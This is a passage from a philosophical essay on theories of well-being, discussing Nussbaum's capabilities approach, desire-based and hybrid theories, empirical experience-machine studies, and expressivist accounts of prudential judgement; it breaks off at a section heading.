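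Nussbaum argues that a government may not trade one capability for another, because capabilities differ in kind and each is a separate entitlement. If a government closes girls' schools and spends the savings on hospitals, the gain in health might outweigh the loss on a single scale of welfare. For Nussbaum, the girls have still suffered an injustice that better hospitals cannot make up for. She allows that a state may have to set priorities for a time, but she still counts what it postpones as a failure of justice. Her view makes clear what a poor government owes its people but gives it much less help in deciding what to provide first.

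### Why governments should aim at opportunities

Nussbaum thinks that governments should secure capabilities and leave adults to decide which to use, even though she partly agrees with the objection that functionings matter more. Being able to eat, for example, does not keep people alive unless they eat. She says that if people slept all through life, their capabilities would be "pointless and idle".

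Nussbaum's main reason for making capabilities the political goal, rather than functionings, is respect for choice. A state that makes its citizens able to be healthy treats them differently from a state that makes them live healthily, even if the hospitals are the same. She also thinks that people with different religions can agree on capabilities when they couldn't agree on functionings. The American Amish, for example, believe that taking part in politics is wrong. Compulsory voting would violate their faith, but they can support everyone's right to vote.

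Some people who use the approach disagree with this. The American philosopher Richard Arneson has defended policies that push people into healthy habits. If illness makes a life worse and a mild penalty would prevent it, his argument has some force, and Nussbaum has to say that the freedom to live unhealthily matters more than the health lost.

Nussbaum makes some exceptions to her rule that governments should secure capabilities and let people choose whether to use them. She would require children to go to school, because otherwise they will lack capabilities as adults. She would forbid slavery even if somebody entered it by contract. She also thinks a government must not make respect optional. She imagines a government that gives each citizen a penny, treats those who pay it back with respect, and humiliates those who keep it. She finds this unacceptable, though everyone could have avoided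 humiliation. The example suggests that being treated with respect isn't really a capability. Katzer (2010), in *The Basis of Universal Liberal Principles in Nussbaum's Political Philosophy*, makes this point about the wording of the seventh item on her list, since freedom from humiliation depends on how others behave and is not a power that a person exercises.

### Human nature seen from inside

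Nussbaum has justified her list in different ways, which support different conclusions about well-being. She began with Aristotle, whose political theory is her model for thinking about distribution in *Nature, Function, and Capability* (Nussbaum 1988). In a 1992 article she defended what she called "Aristotelian essentialism", the view that some features belong to every human life, whatever the culture, and that a person's good depends on them. The term "essentialism" was unpopular in the humanities, and when she republished the article a year later, the title had "universalism" instead, as Ball notes.

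Katzer distinguishes two methods in Nussbaum's early work, neither of which makes her essentialism depend on biology in the way one might expect. The first is to read the myths and stories in which people of many times and places have described what it is to be human. The second is to ask what changes someone could undergo and still be one of us, and what a life must contain before we recognise it as human. If we met intelligent creatures who could not weigh one course of action against another, for example, we would probably think them profoundly different from ourselves, which is a reason to put practical reason on the list.

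Both methods examine human life from the point of view of people who are living it and already care about some parts of it more than others. *Realistischer Humanismus* (Kallhoff, 2017) quotes Rosalind Hursthouse, who says that Nussbaum reads Aristotle's idea of human nature as "internal and evaluative" and not as scientific in the modern sense. A zoologist can report that humans make fires and kill for fun, but that report doesn't settle whether a life without fire-making would still be recognisably human or would lack anything important. Nussbaum therefore doesn't need Aristotle's belief in natural purposes. She developed this reading in 1995, partly in answer to Bernard Williams.

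But she no longer derives values from neutral facts, because her account is evaluative from the start. This need not make her results subjective. If storytellers from cultures with no contact all treated friendship as central to life, that would be some evidence that it is. In "Non-Relative Virtues" she argued that cultures at least face the same areas of experience, such as mortality and bodily need.

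Katzer accepts that practical reason and a need for other people are found almost everywhere, but he doubts that the methods justify Nussbaum's full list. A slave labourer in ancient Rome had no political control and was plainly a human being, so political control is not necessary for a human life. The threshold is even harder to justify in this way, because people far below it are still human. If they weren't, the theory would have no one to help. If the test were whether we recognise a life as human, the threshold would be bare survival.

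The stories might set it higher, but they conflict. Katzer cites the Roman tale of Menenius Agrippa, who persuaded rebellious commoners that a city is like a body in which each part has its own place. Many people have used such comparisons to justify rule by the well-born. Nietzsche, whom many have read almost as a maker of myths, admired the man who masters others, which not everyone can do. A reader who finds equality in the world's stories has probably chosen them with equality in mind.

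Moody-Adams (1998), in *The Virtue of Nussbaum's Essentialism*, is more sympathetic. She thinks the approach gives people ways to criticise their own societies while respecting the details of how they live. But she says Nussbaum's confidence in criticism from within requires a better account of how cultures are open to moral change. One could add that the commoners in Katzer's example had rebelled before anyone told them the tale. A culture's best-known stories may record the views of the people in charge, so a fair reading of how it understands itself would have to include the views of those who objected.

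### Dignity and considered judgement

In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum starts from human dignity and asks what sort of life is worthy of it. She takes from the young Marx the idea of "truly human functioning". A starving person may grab at food as an animal would, whereas eating in a human way also involves company and choice. She asks the reader to imagine a life without each capability on her list and judge whether it would be worthy of a human being. She argues for bodily integrity by pointing to how sexual violence damages lives, and for education by citing Adam Smith's description of people whose capabilities are "mutilated and deformed" without it.

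Nussbaum treats these as considered judgements, meaning ones that survive reflection and comparison with other judgements and principles. When a principle conflicts with a judgement, we revise the principle if we can't give up the judgement, but sometimes we find that the judgement was a prejudice. The American philosopher John Rawls made this method familiar in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). It can correct mistakes, but two people who start with very different judgements may still disagree after using it.

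Katzer thinks dignity does explain why the list calls for democracy and equal liberties. In its modern sense, dignity implies that all human beings have equal moral status, and a society denies some people that status if they have no vote or may not worship as they choose. But this means Nussbaum has assumed equality from the start. In Katzer's view, her list records what people may *claim* from one another as well as what they need to live well, and those can differ. A contented subject of a kindly king, for example, might gain nothing for herself from a vote but still have a right to one.

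Katzer doesn't regard this as a fault in a theory of justice, and it isn't one. But it means readers can't assume that the list of capabilities is also a list of what is good for people. Food and freedom from assault clearly belong on both lists. The argument from dignity for equal political rights is strong, but the claim that each person's own life goes better with them needs separate support.

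### The turn to political liberalism

In 1990 Nussbaum criticised Rawls for using too restricted an idea of the good, but a few years later she had adopted much of his position. Ball traces the change to a paper she read in 1994, soon after Rawls published *Political Liberalism*. Rawls had argued that citizens of a free society will always disagree about religion and the purpose of life, so political principles should not rest on any one answer. Citizens might still accept the same principles, each for their own reasons, which he called an "overlapping consensus".

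Nussbaum now presents her list in the same way, for political purposes only and without a basis in metaphysics. A Catholic can support the ten capabilities because she believes God made human beings in his image, and an atheist can support them for some other reason. Even a woman who believes that women should live in seclusion can support them for all women, though she will use few of them herself. Nussbaum contrasts this with the liberalism of John Stuart Mill and Joseph Raz, who held that autonomy is an essential part of a valuable life. She argues that a state that taught this would tell members of authoritarian religions that their lives are worth less, and would show them too little respect.

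Nussbaum acknowledges that no such consensus yet exists worldwide. Katzer observes that more than 160 states have ratified the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, but that many of them support it in little more than words. Nussbaum claims that people *would* agree if they could criticise their traditions free from intimidation and hierarchy. Katzer replies that even academics who debate under roughly those conditions still disagree about liberal principles. Agreement becomes likely once everyone starts from equal human dignity, but that starting point is the most contested part of what they are supposed to agree on.

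Johnson, in *Political Liberal or Comprehensive Capabilities*, argues that Nussbaum cannot meet her own standard of respect for dissenting citizens and should openly defend a fuller liberal view of the good. Such a defence would fit her earlier writings, but it would lose her the support of citizens who could accept equal education for girls as a political principle but not as part of somebody else's philosophy of life. That is a serious loss for someone designing a constitution, but it gives a philosopher who only wants to know what is good for people no reason to avoid the fuller view.

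### Sen's refusal, and bad freedoms

Nussbaum reports that Sen declines to endorse a list of capabilities out of respect for democratic deliberation. He thinks people should settle such matters for themselves, and that a list announced in international debate can inhibit them. Nussbaum answers by separating justification from implementation. Good arguments may show that every nation ought to educate its girls, but it doesn't follow that outsiders may force a nation to do so. She would permit sanctions or military action only against grave crimes against humanity. She adds that Sen himself writes as if health, education and basic liberties were not up for negotiation.

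Nussbaum also argues that a general appeal to freedom is not enough, because some freedoms are harmful or trivial. The freedom of businesses to pollute reduces other people's freedom to enjoy clean surroundings. Men in many societies have cherished the freedom to have sex with their wives without consent. The freedom to ride a motorcycle without a helmet is neither very good nor very bad. Sen replied, in discussion, that freedom is always good in itself, though people can use it badly. He compared it to men's strength, which is good even though some men use it to beat women. This did not satisfy Nussbaum, because the description of a freedom to rape one's wife without penalty already includes the injustice, so it is not a good freedom that someone could misuse.

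Nussbaum wins this exchange, but it creates a difficulty for her. In *Creating Capabilities* she says that options are freedoms and that "freedom has intrinsic value". But if some opportunities are worthless or bad, being an option isn't enough to make an opportunity valuable. Its value must depend at least partly on what it is an opportunity to do, so she needs a view about which functionings are worth having. She could say only which ones matter for citizenship, but her examples of love, play and concern for animals seem to draw on some idea of what makes a life good.

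Sen can reasonably do his work without drawing up a list of capabilities. Crooked Timber's *Martha Nussbaum's Creating Capabilities* (2011) notes that he used the approach to assess the quality of life, while Nussbaum uses it to define duties of governments. Somebody comparing health in two countries can choose the capabilities that matter for the comparison, but to call a country unjust, they must be able to say what it has failed to provide.

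### Whose intuitions?

The feminist philosopher Alison Jaggar argued in 2006 that Nussbaum's methods leave too much authority with Nussbaum. Nussbaum consults women in poor countries and says her list is open to revision, but she decides whose testimony to trust and which revisions to make. Appeals to what people would say under better conditions make this worse in one respect, because a philosopher can always attribute disagreement to conditions that were not good enough.

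Nussbaum can reply that having a single author doesn't make a list false. She asks readers which item they would be willing to see people live without, and a critic who can't name one has some reason to accept the list. This reply is convincing for nourishment or safety from assault, which people almost everywhere complain of lacking, but less so for concern for other species or the exact liberties in the tenth item, where a reader from another tradition might well name something to drop. Nussbaum's own judgement can't settle whether these disputed items belong, so it matters a good deal who took part in the discussion and who could change its result.

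### What Nussbaum still claims about well-being

The later Nussbaum is still not a relativist. She says that the United States isn't morally justified in denying a fundamental right to health care just because it chooses not to recognise one. She also doesn't base entitlements on what people want. Motorcyclists might pay a lot to ride without helmets, and many citizens would pay very little for the vote, yet she counts only the vote as an entitlement. Her claims about *justice* therefore don't depend on what a person wants or what that person's society has agreed.

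In ETHOS's *Interview with Martha C Nussbaum* (2007), Nussbaum describes her theory as a "minimum threshold conception of justice". She does not offer it as a general account of well-being. In *Creating Capabilities* she says that political liberalism requires her to refrain from "any comprehensive account of value", and she declines to assess the overall quality of life in a society. Sen, who gives no list of capabilities, is willing to use capabilities to make that assessment.

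A minimum leaves out most of what people want to know about a good life. Suppose the Ana who inherits money and spends forty years in front of the television had a good education, is free to work, vote, marry and travel, and lives in a country that meets all ten thresholds. Aristotle would say that she has wasted her life, however contented she is. In 1992 Nussbaum could have said something close to that, because she then took well-being to consist in exercising the central capabilities, not merely having them. In her later theory she can say only that Ana's society has treated Ana justly. She leaves the question of whether Ana's life has gone well to Ana's own religion or philosophy, and two people who accept every item on the list may disagree about it.

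## The view that well-being depends on a person's own attitudes

Nussbaum leaves Ana to judge whether her life has gone well, because citizens disagree about such things and a government should respect its citizens. Subjectivists about well-being would ask Ana because they think her attitudes help determine whether her life has gone well. They hold that nothing is good for her in itself unless she wants it, likes it or would endorse it.

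### Goods that leave a person cold

The American philosopher Peter Railton gave the best-known argument for this view in 1986. He thought that whatever is good in itself for a person must be something she would find at least somewhat attractive if she were rational and aware. Any other view, he wrote, would be "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". Philosophers now call this requirement resonance.

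The argument against attitude-independent goods generalises from cases like the following. Suppose a theory of well-being implies that Ana should become a mathematician. She learns the subject and proves some good theorems, but she never finds the work worthwhile, though she understands it perfectly well. Other people may admire the theorems, but it is hard to say how they have benefited *her*.

1. If something is good for a person in itself, she would care about it at least a little if she were thinking clearly and knew the facts.
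2. For anything on an objective list, such as knowledge or achievement, there could be a clear-headed and informed person who did not care about it at all.
3. So nothing on the list is good for people regardless of their attitudes.

An Aristotelian can reject the second premise and say that anyone who really knew what friendship was like would care about it. That is a bold claim about human psychology, and Ana, who has a friend and wishes she hadn't, seems to be a counterexample. The list theorist can instead reject the first premise, but must then accept that the bored mathematician's theorems are good for her. I think the argument is persuasive for learning and achievement. But even if it succeeds, it shows only that a person's attitudes are necessary for her good, not that they are sufficient.

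The Canadian philosopher L. W. Sumner went further in 1996, arguing that welfare is a matter of how a life goes from the point of view of the subject living it. He thinks a theory that ignores this point of view is not about welfare. Nothing is good or bad for a knife, on his view, because a knife has no point of view. His theory equates well-being with satisfaction with one's life, provided that the satisfaction is informed and autonomous. He prefers satisfaction to desire partly because people often get what they wanted and find it disappointing.

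Badhwar, in *Objectivity and Subjectivity in Theories of Well-being*, reports another of Sumner's arguments. A paragon of virtue, or someone who has developed every important human capacity, could find little satisfaction in any of it. Sumner infers that moral and perfectionist standards measure something other than well-being. Badhwar replies that the example shows only that virtue isn't enough for well-being, and a good life might still require it. She is right about the logic, but an objectivist then needs a positive reason to think that virtue is required, and Sumner's point about the subject's perspective still makes such a reason hard to give.

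### Lives that suit different people

Many contented carpenters would be miserable as philosophers. Subjectivists can easily explain this, since they think that different things are good for people who want and enjoy different things. Aristotle, by contrast, thought that the philosopher's life was the best of all and that nobody would freely choose a life of manual labour.

A list theorist can explain much of it too, because a carpenter and a philosopher may both achieve something. Weighing the goods is harder for the list theorist. If Ana cares a great deal about her friends and very little about her career, while her sister has the opposite priorities, a promotion that means moving away from friends might be bad for Ana and good for her sister. The subjectivist takes the weights from each woman's own priorities, but the list theorist has to find them somewhere else or explain why the same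 two goods should count differently for each sister.

The view also seems respectful, because it does not measure Ana's life against the tastes of professors. Critics often call objective lists elitist for doing so. Crisp, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, answers that a theory could be both elitist and true, and adds that a theory of well-being does not by itself entitle anyone to interfere in other people's lives.

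Subjectivists have to accept that ugly attitudes, too, can determine what is good for a person. Badhwar objects that, on such theories, discriminating against members of some group could be good for a man. A subjectivist can accept this and still condemn him, since a wicked man's life may go well for him.

### From actual wants to informed ones

Desire theories became dominant largely through economics. Pleasures are hard to measure and harder to compare between people, whereas choices reveal preferences, and economists can use money to measure the strength of those preferences. But Crisp describes cases that make it difficult to equate a person's good with getting what she happens to want.

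A theory that equates well-being with getting what one wants must count desires over a whole life, not only present ones. Suppose a boy whose mother has forbidden him to go to a nightclub holds a gun to his own head and wants to pull the trigger to punish her. Doing so would satisfy his present desire but would not be good for him. Simply adding up the desires satisfied over a life doesn't work either. Derek Parfit imagined a free and plentiful drug that gives no pleasure but causes a strong desire for more every morning, and severe suffering if the desire goes unmet. An addict would satisfy thousands of strong desires and gain nothing. The theorist can reply by giving priority to desires about the shape of one's life, including the desire not to be an addict.

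The orphan monk is still a problem for this view. He began his training as a small child, and when someone offers him work outside the monastery as a cook or a gardener, he refuses because he has no idea what either life would be like. He might have been happier as a gardener. Desire theorists therefore turn to what he would want if he knew all the relevant facts. These must be *non-evaluative* facts, such as how gardeners spend their days and how it feels. If they included the fact that gardening was the better life for him, the theory would assume what it was supposed to explain.

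### Railton's adviser

What a person would want if she were fully informed doesn't always suit her as she is. If Ana knew everything about Lisbon, she would not want a guidebook, but she may need one because she doesn't know the city that well. Railton's solution was to ask what a fully informed version of a person would want her actual self to want, if the informed version were about to take the actual self's place.

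Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill and craves milk, unaware that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him feel worse. Railton imagines "Lonnie-Plus", who has complete knowledge of Lonnie's body, character and surroundings and makes no mistakes in reasoning. Lonnie-Plus would want Lonnie to want clear fluids, so clear fluids are in Lonnie's interest. Ordinary facts about Lonnie's constitution and situation make this true, and they hold whether or not anyone imagines Lonnie-Plus. Lonnie can also discover them by trying a clear drink and feeling better.

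The example works partly because Lonnie already wants to feel well and is wrong only about the means. Choosing between whole lives is much harder. David Sobel argued in 1994 that an adviser would have to know what each possible life is like from the inside, and that one mind may not be able to hold all of this knowledge at once. Someone who vividly remembers a life of luxury can't also know firsthand how a simple life feels to a person who has known nothing else. If the adviser forgets each life before sampling the next, she will have trouble comparing them at the end. After everything she has experienced, she might also find ordinary human life so limited that she would rather her actual self were dead.

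Resonance causes a further problem. If Ana's adviser, after a thousand imaginary lives, wants her to take up opera, and Ana hates opera and always will, the recommendation appeals to her no more than an item on an objective list might. Crisp thinks that giving someone what she would want if informed does not benefit her unless she actually wants it. He regards a theory that says otherwise as an objective-list theory that uses desires to find out what is on the list.

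Railton could answer that the adviser starts with Ana's own character, so her advice is not an outsider's. But this answer becomes weaker the more the information changes the adviser, and if it changes her very little, she may share the monk's ignorance. Modest idealisation seems defensible, because someone who wants a job under a false description doesn't really want *that* job, but this doesn't show that an omniscient stranger's advice settles what is good for Ana.

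### Counting grass

More information might not remove every strange desire. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls imagined a man who solves difficult mathematical problems for a living and whose only pleasure is counting blades of grass. Later versions make the counter a brilliant Harvard mathematician who knows all her options. Philosophers often use this example to argue against desire theories, though Rawls himself did not. He thought we would first suspect a neurosis, but that if we ruled one out, we should accept that the man's good consists in counting grass.

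Subjectivists can make this conclusion easier to accept. It is hard not to picture the grass counter as bored, lonely or compulsive, but the example excludes all of that. We should also compare her life with the alternative. If she would loathe doing mathematics, counting grass does seem better for her.

A critic can ask us to imagine that a harmless pill would have made her love mathematics exactly as much as she loves counting, with the same pleasure and the same success in getting what she wants. Many people would say she would have been better off with the pill. If they are right, the worth of what she cares about affects how good her life is for her. A subjectivist has to say that the two lives are equally good for her, and that mathematics only looks better because it matters to the rest of us. This reply is consistent, and Crisp describes the case as philosophical "bedrock", where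 further argument may not help. I find the comparison harder to dismiss than the original example, because the woman's attitudes can't explain the difference.

### What the experience machine tests

Nozick's experience machine is a problem for theories on which only how a life feels matters. Desire theorists usually welcome the example, since someone who wants to write a novel, and on the machine only seems to write one, doesn't get what she wanted. Sumner can say that her satisfaction doesn't count if she would lose it on learning the truth. Both replies also apply to Shelly Kagan's deceived businessman, who feels loved and respected while his family and colleagues only pretend.

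But some people want to plug in, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out that, on a standard desire theory, they would be better off doing so. A desire theorist can accept this and say that someone who cares only about experiences is no worse off for having nothing else. Whether this is a serious problem for the theory depends on how confident we are that life on the machine would be poor for anybody. Nozick thought people refuse the machine because reality matters to them, and several philosophers have tested this explanation.

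De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, reversed the experience machine story. Students read that they had lived their lives so far on a machine, and had to choose between staying and returning to reality. McConnell Center's *A response to experience machine* (2022) reproduces part of the wording. An official apologises, explaining that "You were not supposed to be connected; someone else was," and promises that anyone who stays will have the conversation erased from their memory. As The Chronicle of Higher Education reported, 54 per cent chose reality when they knew nothing about their real lives. Only 13 per cent did when reality was a maximum-security prison, and 50 per cent did when it was life as a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

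De Brigard attributed these answers to status quo bias, an irrational preference for things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers 2013) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly gave students either a mug or a chocolate bar. Only about 10 per cent swapped, though swapping was free. If people prefer to keep whichever item they were given, they may well also prefer to keep the only life they remember.

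The Monaco result is the most informative, because half the students turned down both reality and a fortune. The prison result is much less informative, since someone can value reality and still not want to go to prison for it. The samples were also small. *Experience Machine Experiments* (Weijers 2018) reports 24 students for each version, which leaves a margin of error of about 20 percentage points. De Brigard's stories also don't remove the bias, because they make the machine the familiar option.

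In *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!*, Weijers (2014) tried to balance the two options. He gave first-year philosophy and marketing students one of several stories. Of the 79 who read Nozick's, 66 (84 per cent) refused the machine. Another group of about 80 read about Boris, a stranger who has unknowingly spent half his life on a machine and half in reality, and has had nearly all his best experiences on the machine. Asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring the effects on his family and society, 54.5 per cent chose the machine.

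The shift is large, but the bias probably doesn't account for all of it. Weijers's later slides break the shift down by comparing intermediate versions of the story. Rewriting the story to remove distractions added 16 percentage points to the share of people choosing the machine, choosing for a stranger added 12, and splitting Boris's past between the machine and reality added another 12. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, about a third of the students who refused Nozick's machine gave reasons that contradicted the story, such as a fear that the machine would break down. Löhr (2018), in *The experience machine and the expertise defense*, found that philosophers were about as prone to such lapses as other people.

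Someone who chooses the machine for Boris need not be a hedonist either. Rowland (2017) points out in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's life on the machine would be far more enjoyable, so a person could value reality but think that the extra pleasure outweighed it. Rowland gave 81 people recruited online a version in which both lives were equally happy, and 73 chose reality. Participants could not answer that the lives were equally good, although only one of the 73 wrote that the choice made no difference. Even so, anyone who thinks reality *might* matter has a reason to choose it when they would lose no happiness by doing so. The result suggests that most people give reality some value, but it does not show how much.

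In his 2018 survey, Weijers also tested whether attachment to other people explains the refusals. Of 140 people, 42 per cent said they should accept a permanent place on a machine. In a second group of 101, who also read that their family and friends were all already in their own machines, 68 per cent said so. Neither choice would reunite them with the people they loved, though the machine would supply convincing copies. So part of what looks like attachment to reality, or to the status quo, may be attachment to particular people. Such attachment is not obviously a bias, and it is a problem for hedonists, since a good enough copy would feel the same.

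The experiments undermine the claim that nearly everyone refuses the machine because reality is good in itself. They don't show that reality has no such value, or that only pleasure matters. They are less of a problem for desire theories, which allow reality to matter more to some people than to others. A desire theorist should also hesitate to call it irrational to prefer one's present life. If Ana still prefers her own life after learning all about the alternatives, that preference seems to count as much as any other.

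### Worthwhile things that a person cares about

The bored mathematician has no interest in her work, and the grass counter is interested in something that hardly seems worthwhile. Parfit suggested in 1984 that a good life might need both worthwhile activities and a strong desire to engage in them. Philosophers call such theories hybrids. Kagan explored one in 2009 on which well-being consists in enjoying things that are objectively good. William Lauinger has defended another, on which something benefits a person only if it is a basic human good and she desires it. Badhwar likewise thinks that beauty and close relationships are valuable in a human life whoever enjoys them, but that they become part of a particular person's well-being only if she takes to them.

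One simple way to picture a hybrid view is to score a thing's worth and the person's enjoyment of it from 0 to 10 and multiply the two. A theorem worth 8 adds nothing to Ana's well-being if she doesn't enjoy it, but adds 40 if she comes to enjoy it at 5. Counting the blades of grass on a lawn, worth 0, adds nothing even if she enjoys it at 9. The numbers are only illustrative, but they show how a hybrid view combines the subjectivist's judgement about the unenjoyed theorem with the objectivist's judgement about counting grass.

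Each side also has to give something up. Subjectivists lose the idea that a harmless enjoyment is good for someone just because she enjoys it. A hybrid theorist can soften this by giving sunbathing, and perhaps even grass-counting, a worth of 1 or 2, which seems sensible anyway. Objectivists lose more. If Ana had no desire at all to be healthy, Lauinger's condition would imply that health was not good for her in itself, which is hard to believe. A defender can say that almost everyone has some desire to be healthy, even if depression or habit conceals it. That may be true of health, but a similar claim about knowledge or achievement is less plausible.

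Hybrid theories also differ on which attitude matters. Ana presumably enjoys her neighbour's company, but she doesn't want the friendship. The friendship benefits her if enjoying a good thing is enough, but not if she has to want it. Pain also needs a separate account, since agony is bad for a person whether or not it is about something bad.

On a more moderate hybrid view, friendship or knowledge does a person a little good even when she is indifferent to it, and much more when she cares about it. That would satisfy many objectivists, but it means resonance is no longer strictly required. Both kinds of hybrid also need an explanation of why friendship is worth caring about and counting grass is not, and that explanation can't come from Ana's attitudes.

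## The view that judgements of well-being express attitudes

Expressivists hold that anyone who calls friendship good for Ana is expressing an attitude, a plan or a norm. So if Ana's own attitudes can't explain why friendship is more worth caring about than counting grass, they think the attitudes of the person making the comparison can.

### From "is" to "ought"

The argument for this view starts with David Hume, who observed in *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40) that writers on morals describe God or human affairs and then switch without warning from "is" to "ought". He said that an "ought" introduces something new, and that they should explain how it could follow from statements of a different kind. Suppose Ana has no friends and rarely leaves her flat. It doesn't follow by logic alone that her life is going badly for her. We have to add that a solitary life is bad for someone like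 Ana, which is already a judgement of value.

A definition might close the gap. If "good for Ana" simply meant "pleasant for Ana", we could infer benefit from pleasure as safely as we infer "unmarried" from "bachelor". G. E. Moore intended his open-question argument of 1903 to rule out such definitions. We can sensibly ask whether something pleasant is good, but not whether a bachelor is unmarried, so "good" doesn't mean "pleasant". Moore thought that every definition in natural terms would fail in the same way, and concluded that goodness is a simple property that the senses can't detect. The argument seems to work equally well for well-being. Hedonists and list theorists seriously ask whether something that would satisfy all Ana's informed desires would be good for her.

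Moore's open question argument proves less than he thought. People could once sensibly ask whether water was H₂O, even though it was H₂O all along. A desire theorist can likewise say that being good for Ana just is satisfying her desires, even if the two phrases differ in meaning. In *Moral Arguments*, the British philosopher Philippa Foot (1958) mentions another complaint, that unless Moore could identify something all the failed definitions lacked, he was close to saying only that goodness is not anything else. The emotivists thought they had identified what was missing. They held that words like "good" express feelings or recommend things, which a plain description does not do.

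A. J. Ayer defended emotivism in *Language, Truth and Logic* (1936) using the verification principle, which holds that a sentence states something only if it is true by definition or if some possible observation would count for or against it. Claims about Moore's property fail this test, because two people could agree about everything they observe and still disagree about what is good. Ayer concluded that value judgements add no factual content, not that they are false. Someone who tells a thief "You acted wrongly in stealing that money" states only that he stole it, and "wrongly" expresses her horror as a tone of voice would. She isn't *reporting* her horror, because her sentence would then be true whenever she felt horrified.

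The verification principle has few defenders now, partly because it is neither true by definition nor can be confirmed by observation, and so fails its own test. Later expressivists kept Ayer's conclusion for a different reason. *How to Be a Prudential Expressivist* (Brown, 2025) quotes Simon Blackburn's argument that, for any fact, there is still a question of what to do about it. Someone who makes a value judgement has already taken a side on that question, so Blackburn thinks they can't just be recognising a fact.

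### Disagreement in attitude

Ayer's theory makes it hard to see how people can disagree about value. If Ana's aunt cheers and her sister groans, neither has contradicted the other. Ayer accepted this and said that disputes about value are really disputes about facts. The American philosopher Charles Stevenson developed a better answer in *Ethics and Language* (1944). Besides disagreeing in belief, people can disagree *in attitude*, as two friends do when they want to eat together but at different restaurants. Ana's aunt and sister may agree that the evenings with the neighbour are pleasant and that Ana wishes they would stop. If the aunt wants them to continue and the sister wants them to end, they still disagree, and each has a motive for changing the other's mind.

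Stevenson's account of how reasons support value judgements is less convincing. He thought the support was psychological, so that a belief counts as a reason if it tends to produce the attitude. Foot objects that each party can then treat whatever she likes as relevant and dismiss the rest. Her argument may fail to persuade, but nobody could call it wrong. If a sad film about another lonely woman changes the sister's mind, it has done everything Stevenson requires of a reason. Foot replies that "evidence is not a sort of medicine" that people take in the hope that it will work.

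R. M. Hare tried to restore a role for logic in value judgements in *The Language of Morals* (1952). He thought that value judgements prescribe, and that we can derive them from a general principle together with a fact. For example, anything that leaves a person friendless is bad for her, and this job would leave Ana friendless, so this job would be bad for her. The inference is valid, but Foot points out that the dispute now concerns the principle. Its defender may support it with a wider principle, but eventually he asserts one without support, and someone else can deny it.

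### Talking about truth

In a project he called quasi-realism, Blackburn set out to show that someone who starts from attitudes alone can justifiably talk as realists do. On his view, saying "It is true that loneliness is bad for Ana" adds nothing to saying that loneliness is bad for her. Anyone who has the attitude can therefore use the words "true" and "fact".

Doubt is harder to explain. When the aunt says "I may be wrong about what is good for Ana", Blackburn takes her to mean that her attitudes might change if she were better informed, more imaginative or more consistent. In 2007 Andy Egan objected that this leaves out one kind of error. Suppose the aunt's view would survive every change that she would count as an improvement. On Blackburn's account, she can think that other people in this position are mistaken, but she can't make sense of the idea that she is. A realist can say that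 she may simply have missed the truth. The case is unusual, since nobody knows that her views would survive every improvement, but a quasi-realist still struggles to allow for this kind of error.

Allan Gibbard developed a version of this view in 1990 and 2003. He holds that to call an action or a feeling rational is to accept norms that permit it. Accepting a norm, on his account, is a state of mind rather like having a plan, and it guides what a person does and feels in real and imagined situations. He treats moral judgements as a special case, in which to judge an act wrong is, roughly, to accept norms that prescribe guilt in the person who does it and anger in others.

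### Wanting things for someone's sake

Expressivists developed their theories to explain moral judgements, and the theories don't transfer easily to judgements of well-being such as "her life is going badly for her". Suppose a man who hates Ana hears that she has lost her job and her friends, and says with delight that her life is going badly for her. He understands the words and means them, but he has no unfavourable attitude to her troubles. If the judgement simply expressed disapproval of how her life was going, he couldn't sincerely make it.

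Fletcher argues in *Taking Prudence Seriously* that judgements of well-being are normative in the same way as moral judgements, and he gives four pieces of evidence. He doesn't defend expressivism, but his argument gives us reason to hesitate before concluding that judgements of well-being are plain descriptions that express no attitudes.

- They use the same vocabulary: "good", "bad", "ought", "reason".
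- They have authority. When nothing moral is at stake, learning that an option would be very bad for you usually settles whether to take it.
- They are closely connected with feelings and motives. We expect someone who judges an option best for herself to prefer it, and think something has gone wrong if she doesn't.
- They allow deep disagreement. People with very different outlooks can dispute what is good for someone without misunderstanding each other.

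The third point concerns what people judge to be good for themselves, and it applies to Ana's enemy too. Brown, in *A Plea for Prudence*, finds Fletcher's comparison persuasive but objects that it doesn't explain what distinguishes judgements of well-being from other normative judgements. Realists can say that judgements of well-being are about a particular kind of fact, but expressivists need a different explanation, and Brown thinks that neither Blackburn nor Gibbard has offered one. Blackburn, for example, takes moral values to include a disposition to approve or disapprove of people according to whether they share those values. This distinguishes moral values from other values, but it doesn't distinguish well-being from beauty.

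Brown borrows an answer from the American philosopher Stephen Darwall, who proposed in 2002 that for something to be good for Ana is for it to be rational to want it for her *insofar as one cares for her*. An expressivist can accept this and explain "rational" as expressivists usually do. On Gibbard's theory, someone who says that an operation would be good for Ana accepts norms that prescribe wanting it for her out of care. The proposal also accounts for the enemy, who can think that anyone who cared about Ana should want her to keep her job, and still be pleased that she has lost it.

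Nearly every commentator on Darwall has objected that his theory is circular. It explains well-being in terms of care, but caring about Ana seems to involve wanting her life to go well. Brown replies in three steps.

1. Replace "wanting Ana's life to go well" with "wanting for Ana whatever it is rational to want for her insofar as one cares for her". This no longer mentions well-being, but it does mention rationality and care.
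2. Explain this desire by its role in the mind. A person has it if her beliefs about what to want for Ana lead her to want those things. The expressivist already explains such beliefs as the acceptance of norms, so she needs no facts about rationality.
3. Replace "cares" with the desires, joys, fears and griefs that make up caring. The desire from step 2 is one of them, so the description still refers back to itself. Brown considers this harmless, because attitudes can depend on one another.

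He gives the example of a hedonist and an ascetic advising a friend on an important decision. Both care about the friend. The hedonist accepts norms that prescribe wanting pleasure for people one cares about, and the ascetic accepts norms that prescribe wanting them to renounce it. They disagree about which norms to accept, so they want different things for the friend. Brown adds what he admits is a somewhat speculative story about how people come to need such norms. Children respond to other people's distress from their second year, but only later to a person's situation in life as a whole. They then need a way to ask which features of that situation deserve their concern.

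The proposal gives expressivists what they lacked, but its weakness is that people want things for those they love that aren't good for them. A father may want his daughter to tell the truth in court although it will ruin her, and this may matter so much to him because he loves her. Brown could reply that the wish comes from respect for honesty, not from care, but he would then have to distinguish the two without defining care as concern for her well-being. It isn't clear that he can, because the only component of care he works out in detail is the desire that someone fare well.

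### Does "good for me" mean that I have a reason?

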